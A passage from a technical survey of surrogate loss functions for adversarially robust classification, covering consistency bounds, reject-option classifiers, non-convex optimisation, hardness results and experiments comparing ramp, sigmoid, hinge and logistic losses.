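In the example with inputs at 0.2 and −1, increasing the norm of the weight from 1 to 5 is enough to give f(x) = 5x a lower surrogate risk than f(x) = −5x. The smallest margin of f(x) = 5x around the larger group is 0.5, so it has no loss there and its surrogate risk is 0.4. The risk of f(x) = −5x remains 0.6. Increasing the norm has the same effect as reducing ρ, so for a fixed norm, a small ρ brings the surrogate close to the adversarial 0-1 loss, but it also brings back the steep step that a surrogate is supposed to avoid.

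### Bounds for a restricted family

An H-consistency bound is a surrogate risk bound in which both excesses are relative to the best function in a family H. Zhong derives such bounds for linear models w·x + b with ‖w‖ ≤ W and |b| ≤ B, where the norm may be smaller than its limit. For the supremum-based ρ-margin loss,

excess adversarial error ≤ (ρ/min{B, ρ}) × (excess surrogate risk + M).

The term M is the surrogate's minimisability gap, which is the smallest risk of any function in H minus the average over inputs of the smallest conditional risk achievable in H at each input separately. The gap is zero under the minimisability assumption described earlier. Zhong's general theorem also subtracts the corresponding gap of the adversarial 0-1 loss from the right-hand side.

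The constant depends on B because a model can set w = 0 and b = B, which gives a score of B everywhere. So at any input, some function has a margin of at least B throughout the ball for the likelier label. Let p be the probability of that label. A function that takes both signs in the ball has a loss of 1 for either label, so its surrogate excess at that input is at least p × min{B, ρ}/ρ and its excess expected adversarial error is p. A function with the wrong sign throughout the ball has a surrogate excess of at least (2p − 1) × min{B, ρ}/ρ and an excess error of 2p − 1. In both cases the surrogate excess is at least min{B, ρ}/ρ times the excess error, and averaging over inputs gives the bound.

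With B = 0.5 and ρ = 1, the constant in the bound is 2, and it falls to 1 once ρ ≤ B. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Zhong replaces B by ΛB, where Λ limits the sum of the absolute output weights and B now limits the intercept inside the units. With Λ = 4 and B = 0.5, the network can produce the same score of 2 for every input, so the constant in the bound is 1 for every ρ up to 2.

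The gap does not shrink during training, and Zhong notes that it cannot be estimated. It accounts for the failure in the example with inputs at 0.2 and −1. Taken separately, the two inputs allow losses of 0.8 and 0, which average to 0.48. The best single model has a risk of 0.60, so M = 0.12. That family has no intercept, but the smallest margin at 0.2 can still reach 0.1, and the same reasoning gives a constant of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The adversarial 0-1 loss has a gap of 0.4, because either input can be protected separately. The bound on the excess error is therefore

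5 × (0 + 0.12) − 0.4 = 0.2,

which is exactly the excess error of f(x) = −x. An excess surrogate risk of zero is compatible with this error because the bound includes M.

Zhong's negative result for the unshifted sigmoid applies to families that contain the zero function and can make the scores all positive or all negative on some ball. Unit-norm linear models do not include the zero function. Their scores always vary across a ball, so the supremum has the effect of a shift by ε. This is why the last column of the table of calibration conditions allows τ = 0. If norms below 1 are also allowed, τ = 0 is no longer guaranteed to suffice.

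If η is at least κ away from one half at almost every input, Zhong obtains bounds for the hinge and the unshifted sigmoid as well. For the supremum-based hinge, the constant is

(1 + 2κ)/(4κ min{B, 1}),

or 1.5 when κ = 1/4 and B ≥ 1. Frank's noise condition, described earlier, applies to the data after an optimal attack, whereas this one applies to the original data and is easier to satisfy. In exchange, the bound contains M, which can be large when balls around differently labelled inputs overlap.

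### Classifiers that may abstain

Allowing a classifier to abstain reverses the role of quasiconcavity. Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2024), in *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, study unit-norm linear models that predict +1 for scores above a threshold r, predict −1 for scores below −r, and abstain in between. Abstaining costs d, which is less than 1/2, and a wrong prediction costs 1. Their adversarial target loss for these models is

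(1 − d) × [y f(x) < −r + ε] + d × [y f(x) ≤ r + ε],

where each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. This is the cost of the decision at y f(x) − ε, the smallest margin the adversary can reach.

Suppose r > ε. Scores between −(r − ε) and r − ε then lead to safe abstention, with loss d. At η = 1/2, any prediction has an expected loss of at least 1/2, so abstaining is best and the surrogate should favour scores near zero. But a quasiconcave conditional risk is symmetric about zero at η = 1/2, so its minimum lies at the extreme scores ±‖x‖, which are predictions when ‖x‖ > r + ε. Shah and colleagues prove that no margin loss with quasiconcave conditional risk is calibrated for this target. The shifted ramp and sigmoid losses are therefore not calibrated here, although the same quasiconcavity makes them calibrated without abstention.

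Differentiable convex losses also fail, but for a different reason. As the labels become less balanced, the best score has to jump from the safe abstention range, which ends at r − ε, to a safe prediction above r + ε. At the jump, a score on each side minimises the conditional risk. If that risk is convex, every score between these two also minimises it, including scores at which the adversary can change the decision.

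Shah and colleagues propose shifted versions of the double ramp and double sigmoid losses, which combine one downward step near −r with another near r. They conjecture that the shifted double sigmoid is calibrated, and offer plots of the conditional risk as evidence for both losses. The plots check whether the best score jumps as soon as η exceeds 1/2, as their calibration theorem requires. However, their formula for the target's conditional risk puts the jump at η = 1 − d. With d = 0.2 and η = 0.6, abstaining has a conditional risk of 0.2 and predicting +1 has 0.4, so a surrogate whose conditional risk is minimised by predicting at this η is not calibrated. The two negative results do not depend on this error, but the plots do not support the proposed losses. It remains open whether either loss is calibrated with a suitable shift and slope.

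## What is lost in optimisation

The guarantees so far apply to functions whose surrogate risk is close to the minimum. Standard algorithms can find such a function for a linear model with a convex loss, but with a non-convex loss they may stop at a poor local minimum. The bounded losses also have flat regions, which slow training and can make the attack used in training less reliable.

### From one convex function to a difference of two

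For a linear model f(x) = w·x + b, the adversary's best move has a simple formula. Moving x by δ changes the score by w·δ. Over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the largest change is ε‖w‖*, where ‖·‖* denotes the dual norm. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. If the adversary may instead change every coordinate by up to ε (an ℓ∞ perturbation), the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. The supremum-based surrogate is then

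φ(m), with m = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖*.

Norms are convex, so m is a concave function of the parameters. If φ is convex and non-increasing, φ(m) is convex, and so is its average over the data. Every local minimum is then global. This still holds under the constraint ‖w‖ ≤ W, but the unit-norm constraint of the previous section removes this guarantee, because the vectors of length 1 do not form a convex set.

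The ρ-margin loss is a difference of two hinges:

φ(α) = (max{0, ρ − α} − max{0, −α})/ρ.

The ramp shifted by τ is half of max{0, 1 + τ − α} − max{0, τ − 1 − α}. Each hinge becomes a convex function of w and b when we substitute m for α, so the adversarial risk is one convex function minus another. The shifted sigmoid splits similarly. Its convex part equals the sigmoid to the right of τ and continues to the left as a straight line of slope −1/4. The subtracted part is that line minus the sigmoid to the left of τ, and zero to the right.

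A difference of convex functions can have many local minima, but it has enough structure for a specialised algorithm.

### One step of the concave-convex procedure

Collobert and colleagues minimise the ramp loss with the concave-convex procedure. Each step replaces the concave part of the objective (the subtracted hinges) with its tangent at the current parameters and minimises the resulting convex function. A tangent to a concave function never lies below it, so the convex function is never below the true objective, and the two are equal at the current parameters. Minimising the convex function therefore cannot increase the objective. For the ramp loss, each step depends only on which examples are on the upper flat part of the loss. There are finitely many such sets of examples and the objective keeps falling, so the procedure stops after finitely many steps.

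As a small example, let f(x) = wx on the real line, with ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1. All labels are +1, 80% of the inputs are at 0.5, and the other 20% are outliers at −4. For positive w, the smallest margins are 0.4w for the main group and −4.1w for the outliers. The lowest possible ρ-margin risk is 0.2. Any w of at least 2.5 attains it but misclassifies the outliers.

The starting point w = 1 has risk 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68. The outliers have a hinge loss of 1 + 4.1w, and the tangent subtracts 4.1w. This leaves a constant 1 for positive w, so the outliers no longer affect the choice of w. The tangent is zero for the main group, so its hinge loss 1 − 0.4w remains. Minimising the sum gives w ≥ 2.5, and a single step reaches the global minimum.

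The procedure can instead start from the solution for the supremum-based hinge loss. The outliers are so far away that they dominate this loss, so the best w is about −0.26. At that w, the worst-case margin is 1 for the outliers and −0.15 for the main group. The tangent cancels the main group's effect on w, and the outliers already have no loss, so the procedure stays where it is, with a ρ-margin risk of 0.8 and an adversarial error of 80%. The ρ-margin risk is lower for the solution with the lower adversarial error, but the procedure never compares the two solutions.

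In their accuracy experiments, Collobert and colleagues start from the hinge solution. Training then needs few further steps, and the total time is less than twice that of an ordinary support vector machine. When they start from a hinge solution computed on part of the data, training is more than twice as fast as the ordinary machine on handwritten digits and more than four times as fast on the Adult data set of 32,562 examples, with similar test errors. Training with a non-convex loss therefore need not be slow. However, these experiments had no adversary, and they do not show how close the results were to the global minimum.

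### Exact solutions by integer programming

To be certain of the global minimum, one can treat the decision to give up on an example as a yes-or-no variable. Brooks (2011), in *Support Vector Machines with the Ramp Loss and the Hard Margin Loss*, formulates ramp-loss training in this way. The formulation doubles the ramp, so that each example costs at most 2. Every example i has a binary variable z_i and a continuous variable ξ_i between 0 and 2, and it adds ξ_i + 2z_i to the cost. If z_i = 0, the model must satisfy

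y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i.

If z_i = 1, the example has a loss of 2 and imposes no constraint. Subtracting ε‖w‖* from the left side accounts for an adversary and keeps the constraint convex, so the same method covers the supremum-based ramp.

Solvers search over the binary variables by branch and bound. They split the problem into cases, compute a lower bound on the cost in each, and discard cases that cannot beat the best solution found. The usual lower bound comes from letting z_i take fractional values and replacing the constraint by

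y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i − Mz_i,

where M is large enough to make the constraint harmless at z_i = 1. A large M makes the bound weak. If M = 100 and an example has a margin of 0, then z_i = 0.01 satisfies the constraint at a cost of 0.02, although the true cost is 1. The solver therefore has to examine a great many cases.

Belotti (2024), in *Spatial branching for a special class of convex MIQO problems*, reduces M by splitting the ranges of the weights as well as the binary variables. The tests use 23 problems, each with 100 points in two dimensions. On the slowest problem, a commercial solver with the earlier techniques needed 1,120 seconds and 10 million cases, while the new method needed 7.5 seconds and about 6,000 cases. The new method finished every problem in under 25 seconds, after a preparatory step of 6 to 10 seconds, but was slower than the old method on three easy problems.

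The gain depends on having few weights. Belotti remarks that a plain grid search over the weights could have beaten the older method on the harder problems. For larger data sets, Carrizosa, Nogales-Gómez and Romero Morales propose two heuristics in *Heuristic Approaches for Support Vector Machines with the Ramp Loss*, one of which ends by training an ordinary support vector machine on a reduced data set. Such methods scale better but lose the guarantee of an optimal solution that motivated the exact approach.

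### Why no algorithm is fast on every distribution

The learning problem is itself hard, even for linear models, so the shape of these losses is only part of the difficulty. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) explains that, when the data distribution is arbitrary, it is computationally intractable to find a halfspace with nearly the smallest adversarial error. A halfspace is the set of inputs to which a linear model gives one label.

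They therefore require the learner's halfspace to withstand only a perturbation slightly smaller than ε, and allow its error to exceed the optimum by a small factor. With 10% slack in both, and inputs in the unit ball, their algorithm for Euclidean perturbations takes time 2^(O(1/ε²)) multiplied by a polynomial in the dimension and the desired accuracy.

The algorithm repeatedly gives an online learner, a relative of the perceptron, an example that its current halfspace gets wrong. On examples that the best halfspace classifies robustly, the learner can make only a limited number of mistakes, roughly 1/(ν²ε²) if the radius may shrink by a fraction ν. But the best halfspace also gets some of the misclassified examples wrong, and these would mislead the learner. The algorithm can't identify them, so it picks at random among the misclassified examples and repeats the whole run until one run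 is likely to have avoided these examples throughout. The number of repetitions is exponential in the number of mistakes. At ε = 0.1 and ν = 0.1, 1/(ν²ε²) is already 10,000, which makes the algorithm impractical at those settings.

A much faster algorithm that outputs a halfspace is unlikely to exist. The same three researchers proved nearly matching lower bounds for the Euclidean case in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019). For ℓ∞ perturbations, the running time rises to d^(O(1/ε²)), where d is the dimension. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the exponent cannot be reduced much when the slack in the radius is a small enough constant. Their proof assumes that finding even approximate solutions to 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about logical formulas, takes exponential time.

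For linear models of unlimited norm, the excess adversarial error is at most the excess ρ-margin risk, as shown earlier. An algorithm that could quickly bring the ρ-margin risk close to its minimum on every distribution would therefore solve the intractable problem. The same is true of any other loss with a comparable bound for linear models, so a surrogate that we can always minimise efficiently cannot have such a bound for every distribution unless the hardness assumptions are false.

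*Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) proves that learning is easier on some distributions: a robust halfspace can be learned in polynomial time when some halfspace has zero adversarial error. The weight vectors that classify every perturbed training example correctly then form a convex set, and the ellipsoid method, a general algorithm for finding a point in such a set, returns one of them. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm, based on a convex surrogate, for the case where random noise flips each label of such a data set with the same probability, below 1/2.

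*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) similarly identifies settings in which minimising a convex surrogate gives the most robust linear classifier. Non-convex losses help most where improving the classifier on some inputs makes it worse on others. For linear models, this is also where the worst-case hardness results apply, so one should not expect a loss to be both safe and easy to minimise on every distribution.

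### Where the gradient disappears

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, for which the slope of the loss matters more than its convexity. If m is the worst-case margin of an example, that example's contribution to the gradient is

φ′(m) × (gradient of m).

The factor φ′(m) scales the example's contribution to the gradient. For the ρ-margin loss, this factor is zero whenever m is negative, so an example that the adversary can cause the model to misclassify has no influence on training, even if another model could easily classify it robustly.

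This can stop gradient descent at its first step. Take two inputs in the plane, (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1, and let ε = 0.5. A linear model without an intercept, whose weight vector has length r and points at angle θ to the horizontal axis, has the worst-case margin r(cos θ − 0.5) at both inputs. This is positive at θ = 0, so a robust classifier exists. But if θ is more than 60° away from zero, both margins are negative and the gradient of the ρ-margin loss is exactly zero. Gradient descent therefore stays where it started for two thirds of starting directions, with an adversarial error of 1. The hinge loss has a slope of −1 at these negative margins, and its gradient turns the weight vector towards θ = 0.

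The shifted sigmoid is never completely flat, but its slope shrinks exponentially. With τ = 1, the slope at a score of −10 has magnitude 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, compared with nearly 1 for the logistic loss. An example with that score therefore contributes about 60,000 times as much to the gradient under the logistic loss.

A larger shift makes the problem worse. The table gives the size of the slope at three scores and the gap φ(0) − C_φ*(1/2), which controls the error bounds.

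| Shift τ | Gap | Slope at 0 | Slope at −2 | Slope at −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.248 | 0.090 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.197 | 0.045 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 0.493 | 0.007 | 0.0009 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

For the sigmoid, the slope at zero has size exactly 1/4 − g², where g is the gap. Because g is squared, a moderate shift reduces the slope only a little. At τ = 1 the gap is almost half of its largest possible value, while the slope at zero has fallen by only about a fifth. Larger shifts reduce the slope much more. Going from τ = 1 to τ = 5 roughly doubles the gap but divides the slope at zero by 30.

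A similar trade-off holds for every shifted odd loss. If the loss is scaled to run from 1 down to 0, the gap is φ(0) − 1/2. Over the negative scores, which are the errors, the loss falls from 1 to φ(0), a total decrease of 1 − φ(0). The gap and this decrease add up to 1/2, so a larger gap means a smaller decrease over the errors. The ρ-margin loss has a gap of 1/2, so it is flat at every negative score.

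The distribution of the remaining slope depends on the units of the score. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(α/10 − 1)) is ten times as wide as the one with τ = 1 and has the same gap. Its slope at −10 is about 0.01, some 600 times that of the narrower sigmoid, but its slope at zero is only 0.02. Widening the loss therefore increases the slope for badly misclassified examples and reduces it for those near the boundary. A network can undo the widening during training by making its scores ten times as large.

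The problem hardly arises when the model's scores stay small, but networks without a limit on their scores lack this protection. Bao and colleagues train linear models on two-dimensional synthetic data by plain gradient descent, taking 3,000 steps of size 0.01 and rescaling the weights and intercept to a joint length of 1 after each step. Inputs in the unit ball then have scores between −1.42 and 1.42, where a sigmoid shifted by 0.5, for example, has a slope of at least 0.11. In their simulations, both the ramp and the sigmoid bring the excess adversarial error towards zero.

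The gradient is zero on the flat part of the ramp loss, so outliers there don't affect training. This was the right result in the example with inputs at 0.5 and −4. But the gradient is also zero for any ordinary example on the flat part that the model has not yet learned.

### Attacking with a different loss

Adversarial training requires the worst point in the ball around each input x, but no formula gives this point for a network. The usual attack starts at or near x, moves the input in the direction that increases the loss, and returns it to the ball whenever it steps outside. Training then holds the resulting point fixed and updates the parameters using the loss there.

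An attack that follows the gradient of the loss can fail on a vulnerable example if the loss is flat there. Let f(x) = 10x, and take the input x = 0.4 with label +1, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 1. The margin at x is 4, so the ρ-margin loss is 0, and it stays at 0 for all inputs above 0.1. The gradient at x is zero, so an attack that starts there does not move. The model then appears robust at x, although the adversary can reach −0.1, where the margin is −1 and the loss is 1.

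To avoid this, the attack can minimise the margin y f(x′) directly, since a point with the smallest margin in the ball is a worst point for every non-increasing φ. In the example, the margin has slope 10 everywhere, so the attack moves steadily to −0.1. Training then evaluates φ at that point. The theory does not require the attack to use the same loss as the training.

The logistic loss is not an obvious choice for the attack, because attacks usually start from a correctly classified input, where the margin is positive, and every loss that tends to zero is nearly flat at large positive margins. At a margin of 10, the logistic slope is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is smaller than the 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ of the sigmoid shifted by 1. If the attack uses only the sign or direction of the gradient, both losses give the same step apart from rounding errors, because the size of the slope only scales the gradient. A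 slope of exactly zero still stops the attack, so the ramp and ρ-margin losses remain unsuitable.

A better attack does not restore the training gradient and, with the ρ-margin loss, can even remove it. If the attack in the example stops early at 0.05, the margin is 0.5 and the loss has a slope of −1, so the training example influences the next update. If the attack continues to −0.1, the slope is zero and the training example has no influence. Only training examples whose worst-case margin lies between 0 and ρ contribute to the gradient.

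### Flatness is not forced

All the consistent losses discussed so far are bounded, but the consistency theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed does not assume that φ has an upper limit. Consider

φ(α) = max{0, 1 − α} for α ≥ 0, and φ(α) = 1 + 0.1|α| for α < 0.

This is the hinge loss with its slope changed from −1 to −0.1 on wrong predictions. The average over the two labels is lowest at a score of 1, where it is (0 + 1.1)/2 = 0.55. Since φ(0) = 1, the condition holds with a gap of 0.45. The theorem therefore implies that the loss is adversarially consistent, although it grows without limit and has a nonzero slope at every negative score.

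Replacing 0.1 by a slope s gives a family of losses that includes the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1 (at s = 0) and the hinge loss (at s = 1). The gap is (1 − s)/2, so every member except the hinge is consistent. A larger s still makes the slope on errors steeper and the gap smaller, but the slope no longer shrinks as the margin becomes more negative. At a margin of −10, the loss with s = 0.1 has 6,000 times the slope of the sigmoid shifted by 1, and its gap is almost twice as large.

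Smooth versions are just as easy to construct. Adding a tenth of the logistic loss to the sigmoid shifted by 1 gives φ(0) ≈ 0.800 and C_φ*(1/2) ≈ 0.705, so the condition holds. The slope at −10 is about 0.1. More generally, because the condition is a strict inequality, adding a sufficiently small multiple of any finite convex loss preserves it. If that loss also meets the theorem's other assumptions, so does the sum.

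What the condition does force is a difference between the two sides of zero. For some α > 0 it requires

φ(−α) − φ(0) < φ(0) − φ(α).

The loss must rise less from 0 to −α than it falls from 0 to α. So, over at least one such interval, its average slope must be less steep for negative margins than for positive ones, although the slope for negative margins does not have to be close to zero.

In the example with two inputs in the plane, the loss with s = 0.1 removes the plateau. At every angle where the ρ-margin gradient vanished, the gradient of this loss has the same direction as the hinge gradient and a tenth of its size. The loss does not remove bad local minima. With inputs at 0.5 and −4, w ≈ −0.26 is still a local minimum, with a surrogate risk of 0.81, while w = 2.5 has a risk of 0.41. The concave-convex procedure also applies to this loss and would again stay at the hinge solution.

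Robustness to outliers also falls, since an example with a margin of −100 now has a loss of 11 instead of 1. The hinge loss would be 101. Consistency does not determine which value of s works best in training.

### What deep networks change

A network's score is not linear in its parameters, so the objective is non-convex even with the hinge or logistic loss, and a convex φ does not guarantee that gradient descent finds the global minimum. Replacing the logistic loss with a shifted sigmoid in a deep network therefore loses no such guarantee. The argument that only convex losses can be optimised reliably is much weaker for deep networks than for linear models, where a convex loss does provide that guarantee.

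The attack is also a non-convex problem under every loss, because the network's score is not a linear function of the input. Networks usually have far more parameters than they need to fit the data, which tends to make training them easier. Dobriban and colleagues point out that the attack lacks this advantage, because the adversary can vary only the input, within a small ball.

Still, the choice of φ matters even when the network is non-convex in its parameters. If φ is convex and non-increasing, the adversarial surrogate risk is convex in f, even when it is not convex in the parameters. A model flexible enough to change its scores in any direction could then always reduce a risk above the minimum by a small change. With the ρ-margin loss, such a model can have a risk of 1 that no small change reduces, because all its worst-case margins are below zero, where the loss is constant. A larger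 network does not remove this obstacle, because it comes from the loss.

The starting point matters for the same reason. Training first with a convex loss, as Collobert and colleagues do for support vector machines, can bring many examples to positive margins before switching to a bounded loss. One could also begin with a small ε and increase it, so that fewer examples start on the plateau. Neither method guarantees a good result, and the example with outliers shows how the first can fail. Both can still help with the plateau problem, which depends on initialisation as much as on the final objective.

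## Experiments that compare the losses

Experiments on the shifted losses cover only linear models with two-dimensional inputs. The main evidence on neural networks concerns a smoothed loss related to the ρ-margin loss. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) introduced this smoothed loss in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*.

### A boundary next to flipped labels

Bao and colleagues first plot two linear classifiers, one trained with a shifted ramp loss and the other with a shifted hinge loss. The data set, advnorm, has two Gaussian classes centred at (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, −0.3), with a standard deviation of 0.142 in each direction. They then relabel as −1 every positive input whose coordinates sum to between 0 and 0.25. These inputs form a strip on the positive side of the line midway between the classes.

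An input counts as vulnerable if it lies within 0.1 of the decision boundary. The ramp classifier leaves 1.2% of inputs vulnerable and the hinge classifier 10.4%, although the hinge classifier makes fewer ordinary errors. The stated Gaussians imply the same trade-off for two boundaries perpendicular to the diagonal:

| Boundary | Ordinary error | Vulnerable | Adversarial error, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
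| Through the origin | 2.1% | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| At the far edge of the strip | 0.1% | 7.1% | 7.2% |

Moving the boundary past the strip corrects the flipped labels but brings it close to many more positive inputs.

It is less clear that the choice of loss produced the two classifiers. The ramp shifted by τ is exactly half the hinge shifted by τ for every margin of τ − 1 or more. At τ = 0.5, the two losses therefore differ only at margins below −0.5. With weights of length 1, at most a negligible share of advnorm has such a margin under either boundary, so both losses must rank the two boundaries in the same order. Getting different classifiers from the two losses would take a shift close to 1 or some difference in training, and the caption does not give the shift.

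### Training on two Gaussian sets

Bao and colleagues also compare the ramp, sigmoid, hinge and logistic losses in the gradient-descent runs described in the previous section. They use advnorm and a simpler set, twonorm, which has the same centres, a standard deviation of 0.1 and no flipped labels, with 500 training points, 500 test points and 20 trials. On both sets, the excess adversarial error tends to zero for the ramp and the sigmoid but not for the logistic loss. The hinge comes close to the optimum on twonorm but fails on advnorm. Bao and colleagues suggest that the hinge does well on twonorm because η changes more sharply around one half there.

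Twonorm is a poor test of the losses. A unit weight vector at angle θ to the diagonal gives margins with mean 0.424 cos θ and standard deviation 0.1. Turning the vector towards the diagonal raises the whole distribution of margins, so among unit vectors the diagonal minimises every non-increasing loss, and it is also the most robust direction. Adding an intercept does not change this for the logistic loss, because the classes are balanced and symmetric. The logistic loss therefore has the right minimiser on twonorm, and its failure there must come from the training.

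The text gives neither the shift nor the radius for these runs, but the shift can be estimated from the paper's list of minimal risks. When margins stay below 1 + τ, the hinge risk is 1 + τ minus the average margin. The diagonal classifier has an average margin of 0.424 on twonorm and 0.419 on advnorm, and the listed hinge risks are 0.778 and 1.100, which fit shifts of about 0.2 and 0.5. The listed ramp risks, 0.389 and 0.550, are half the hinge risks, as expected at such shifts. So the different outcomes for the ramp and the hinge on advnorm probably also come from the training.

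The minimal adversarial error, which is the zero point of the plots, is also uncertain. The value listed for twonorm, 1.2%, fits ε = 0.2, not the ε = 0.1 used elsewhere in the paper. For advnorm, Bao and colleagues estimate a minimum of 6.7% using a kernel density estimate with bandwidth 0.25, which is wider than the classes. Under the stated distribution, however, the diagonal classifier has an error of 2.6% at ε = 0.1 and 5.7% at ε = 0.2. A classifier with an apparent excess error of zero on advnorm may therefore still be a percentage point or more above the true minimum.

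### Pairs of handwritten digits

The largest comparison of the four losses uses MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Bao and colleagues train classifiers to tell 0 from each other digit, with 7,000 images per digit. They reduce each image to two numbers by principal component analysis and hold out a fifth of the images for testing. The models are linear with an intercept, all four losses have a shift of 0.5, and ε is 0.1. Each run takes 1,000 steps of gradient descent. The table gives adversarial errors in per cent, averaged over 50 trials. The last three rows are averages over the nine pairs, and the final row is the difference between the two rows above it.

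| Pair | Ramp | Sigmoid | Hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 8.7 | 32.1 |
| 0 and 2 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 10.9 | 28.1 |
| 0 and 3 | 10.7 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 30.7 |
| 0 and 4 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 26.9 |
| 0 and 5 | 23.3 | 34.0 | 23.3 | 26.9 |
| 0 and 6 | 12.9 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 28.7 |
| 0 and 7 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 9.0 | 30.2 |
| 0 and 8 | 9.6 | 12.3 | 10.0 | 26.3 |
| 0 and 9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 9.2 | 27.9 |
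| Mean adversarial error | 10.3 | 13.0 | 11.4 | 28.6 |
| Mean ordinary error | 4.8 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 20.4 |
| Correct but vulnerable | 5.5 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 8.2 |

The ramp has the lowest error on five of the nine pairs and ties with the hinge on a sixth, but just over half of its average lead over the hinge comes from a single pair, 0 and 1. The convex hinge has lower error than the non-convex sigmoid on seven pairs. Bao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the non-convex losses, especially the ramp, outperform the convex ones.

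### Does calibration explain the MNIST results?

At ε = 0.1, the ramp's corrected calibration range is 0.9 to 1.1. The shift of 0.5 lies outside this range, yet the corrigendum still counts the ramp among the calibrated losses.

However, the corrected range applies to unit-norm models without an intercept, and the trained models have one. If the weights and intercept have a joint length of 1, as in the runs on synthetic data, every input can receive a score of at least 1, even an input at the origin. The original paper's condition, S(ε) > S(1) with S(α) = φ(α) + φ(−α), is then enough for calibration. The ramp at τ = 0.5 meets this condition, since S(0.1) = 1.5 and S(1) = 1.25. It is therefore calibrated for models normalised in this way, although not for the models in the theorem.

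Even so, calibration explains little of the table. The sigmoid is calibrated under both readings but usually does worse than the hinge, which is calibrated under neither. The theory also predicts that convex losses leave too many scores near the boundary, but the last row of the table shows hardly any such effect. The hinge leaves 5.7% of inputs correctly classified but vulnerable, compared with 5.5% for the ramp and 7.1% for the sigmoid. Most of the ramp's advantage comes from making fewer errors on unperturbed inputs.

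Another possible explanation for the ramp's lead is the robustness to outliers described earlier. Apart from the factor of one half, the ramp differs from the hinge here only in ignoring examples with margins below −0.5. That factor halves the ramp's gradient, which has the same effect as a smaller step size.

The logistic results look like a training problem. On 0 and 1, the logistic classifier has an ordinary error of 22.8%, against 3.8% for the hinge. With scores limited to between about -1.4 and 1.4, the logistic loss has a slope of at least about 0.28 in magnitude and is steepest for the examples that the model gets wrong. The theory does not predict such a large error from this loss, so these runs are weak evidence against convex losses in general.

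### Removing the optimiser from the comparison

Awasthi and colleagues consider linear models in the plane with unit norm and no intercept, so a single angle determines each model. For each loss, they choose the best angle on a grid instead of using gradient descent, and they approximate the risks with 10 million samples. The hinge, ramp, sigmoid and logistic losses all have a shift of 0.2.

One data set is the unit-circle example from the section on linear models, with ε ≈ 0.71. The other, called Segments, has positive inputs on a vertical line segment from (0.109, 0) to (0.109, 0.994) and negative inputs on the segment's mirror image through the origin. Its ε is 0.1. The horizontal direction, at 0°, separates the Segments data with a margin of 0.109, which is larger than ε, so it has no adversarial error.

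| Loss | Angle, circle | Adversarial error, circle | Angle, Segments | Adversarial error, Segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 8.1° | 52.6% | 77.6° | 7.8% |
| Ramp | 7.4° | 52.6% | 77.6° | 7.8% |
| Sigmoid | 7.6° | 52.6% | 77.3° | 7.8% |
| Logistic | 8.1° | 52.6% | 76.4° | 7.6% |
| ρ-margin, ρ = 0.109 | not tested | not tested | 0° | 0% |
| Most robust model | 45° | 50.0% | 0° | 0% |

On the circle, all four losses miss the best direction by about 37°. The sigmoid is calibrated here, and so is the ramp at every input that occurs. The ramp's small shift does not prevent this, because all inputs have norm 1 and S(0.71) = 1.2 exceeds S(1) = 1.1. The experiment therefore confirms that calibration does not guarantee consistency for these models. When a grid search replaces training, the logistic loss gives nearly the same result as the others.

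On Segments, the four losses fail although a perfectly robust model exists. The hinge with a shift of 0.2 is linear over the available scores, so minimising it maximises the average margin. Most inputs lie far up or down their segments, so the average margin is largest when the weight vector points nearly vertically. This direction classifies every unperturbed input correctly, but the inputs nearest the horizontal axis are less than 0.1 from the boundary. The narrow hinge max{0, ε/2 − α} does better, but it reaches zero loss at 30°, where the adversarial error is still 1.1%.

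The ρ-margin loss reaches the best direction because its width equals the margin of the data. Only the horizontal direction gives every input a margin of 0.109 and hence zero loss. In practice, nobody would know this margin in advance. If ρ were 0.2, the ρ-margin risk would be lowest at about 40°, with an adversarial error of about 2.6%, which is still lower than with the four other losses but no longer the lowest possible. Awasthi and colleagues also vary the sample size. As it grows, the adversarial error tends to zero with the ρ-margin loss but not with the ramp loss.

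Awasthi and colleagues note that their circle results contradict a figure in the original paper by Bao and colleagues, and trace the discrepancy to a miscalculated minimal adversarial error. The corrigendum to that paper contains new simulations and still reports convergence for the ramp and sigmoid losses on two Gaussian datasets, twonorm and advnorm. These results are compatible with the circle experiment because the most robust direction in both Gaussian datasets is an axis of symmetry, whereas the circle data have no such symmetry.

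### A bounded loss in a neural network

Awasthi and colleagues suggest that inconsistent losses may be one reason why networks trained against attacks have had disappointing results. Testing this would mean training networks with a consistent loss. An experiment by Mao and colleagues, run without an adversary, suggests that this may be hard.

They train ResNet-34, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. One of their losses is the mean absolute error, which is 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes, this is the unshifted sigmoid loss. The network trained with it reaches an accuracy of 90.35% on CIFAR-10 and 8.99% on CIFAR-100, compared with 92.59% and 70.93% for the logistic loss.

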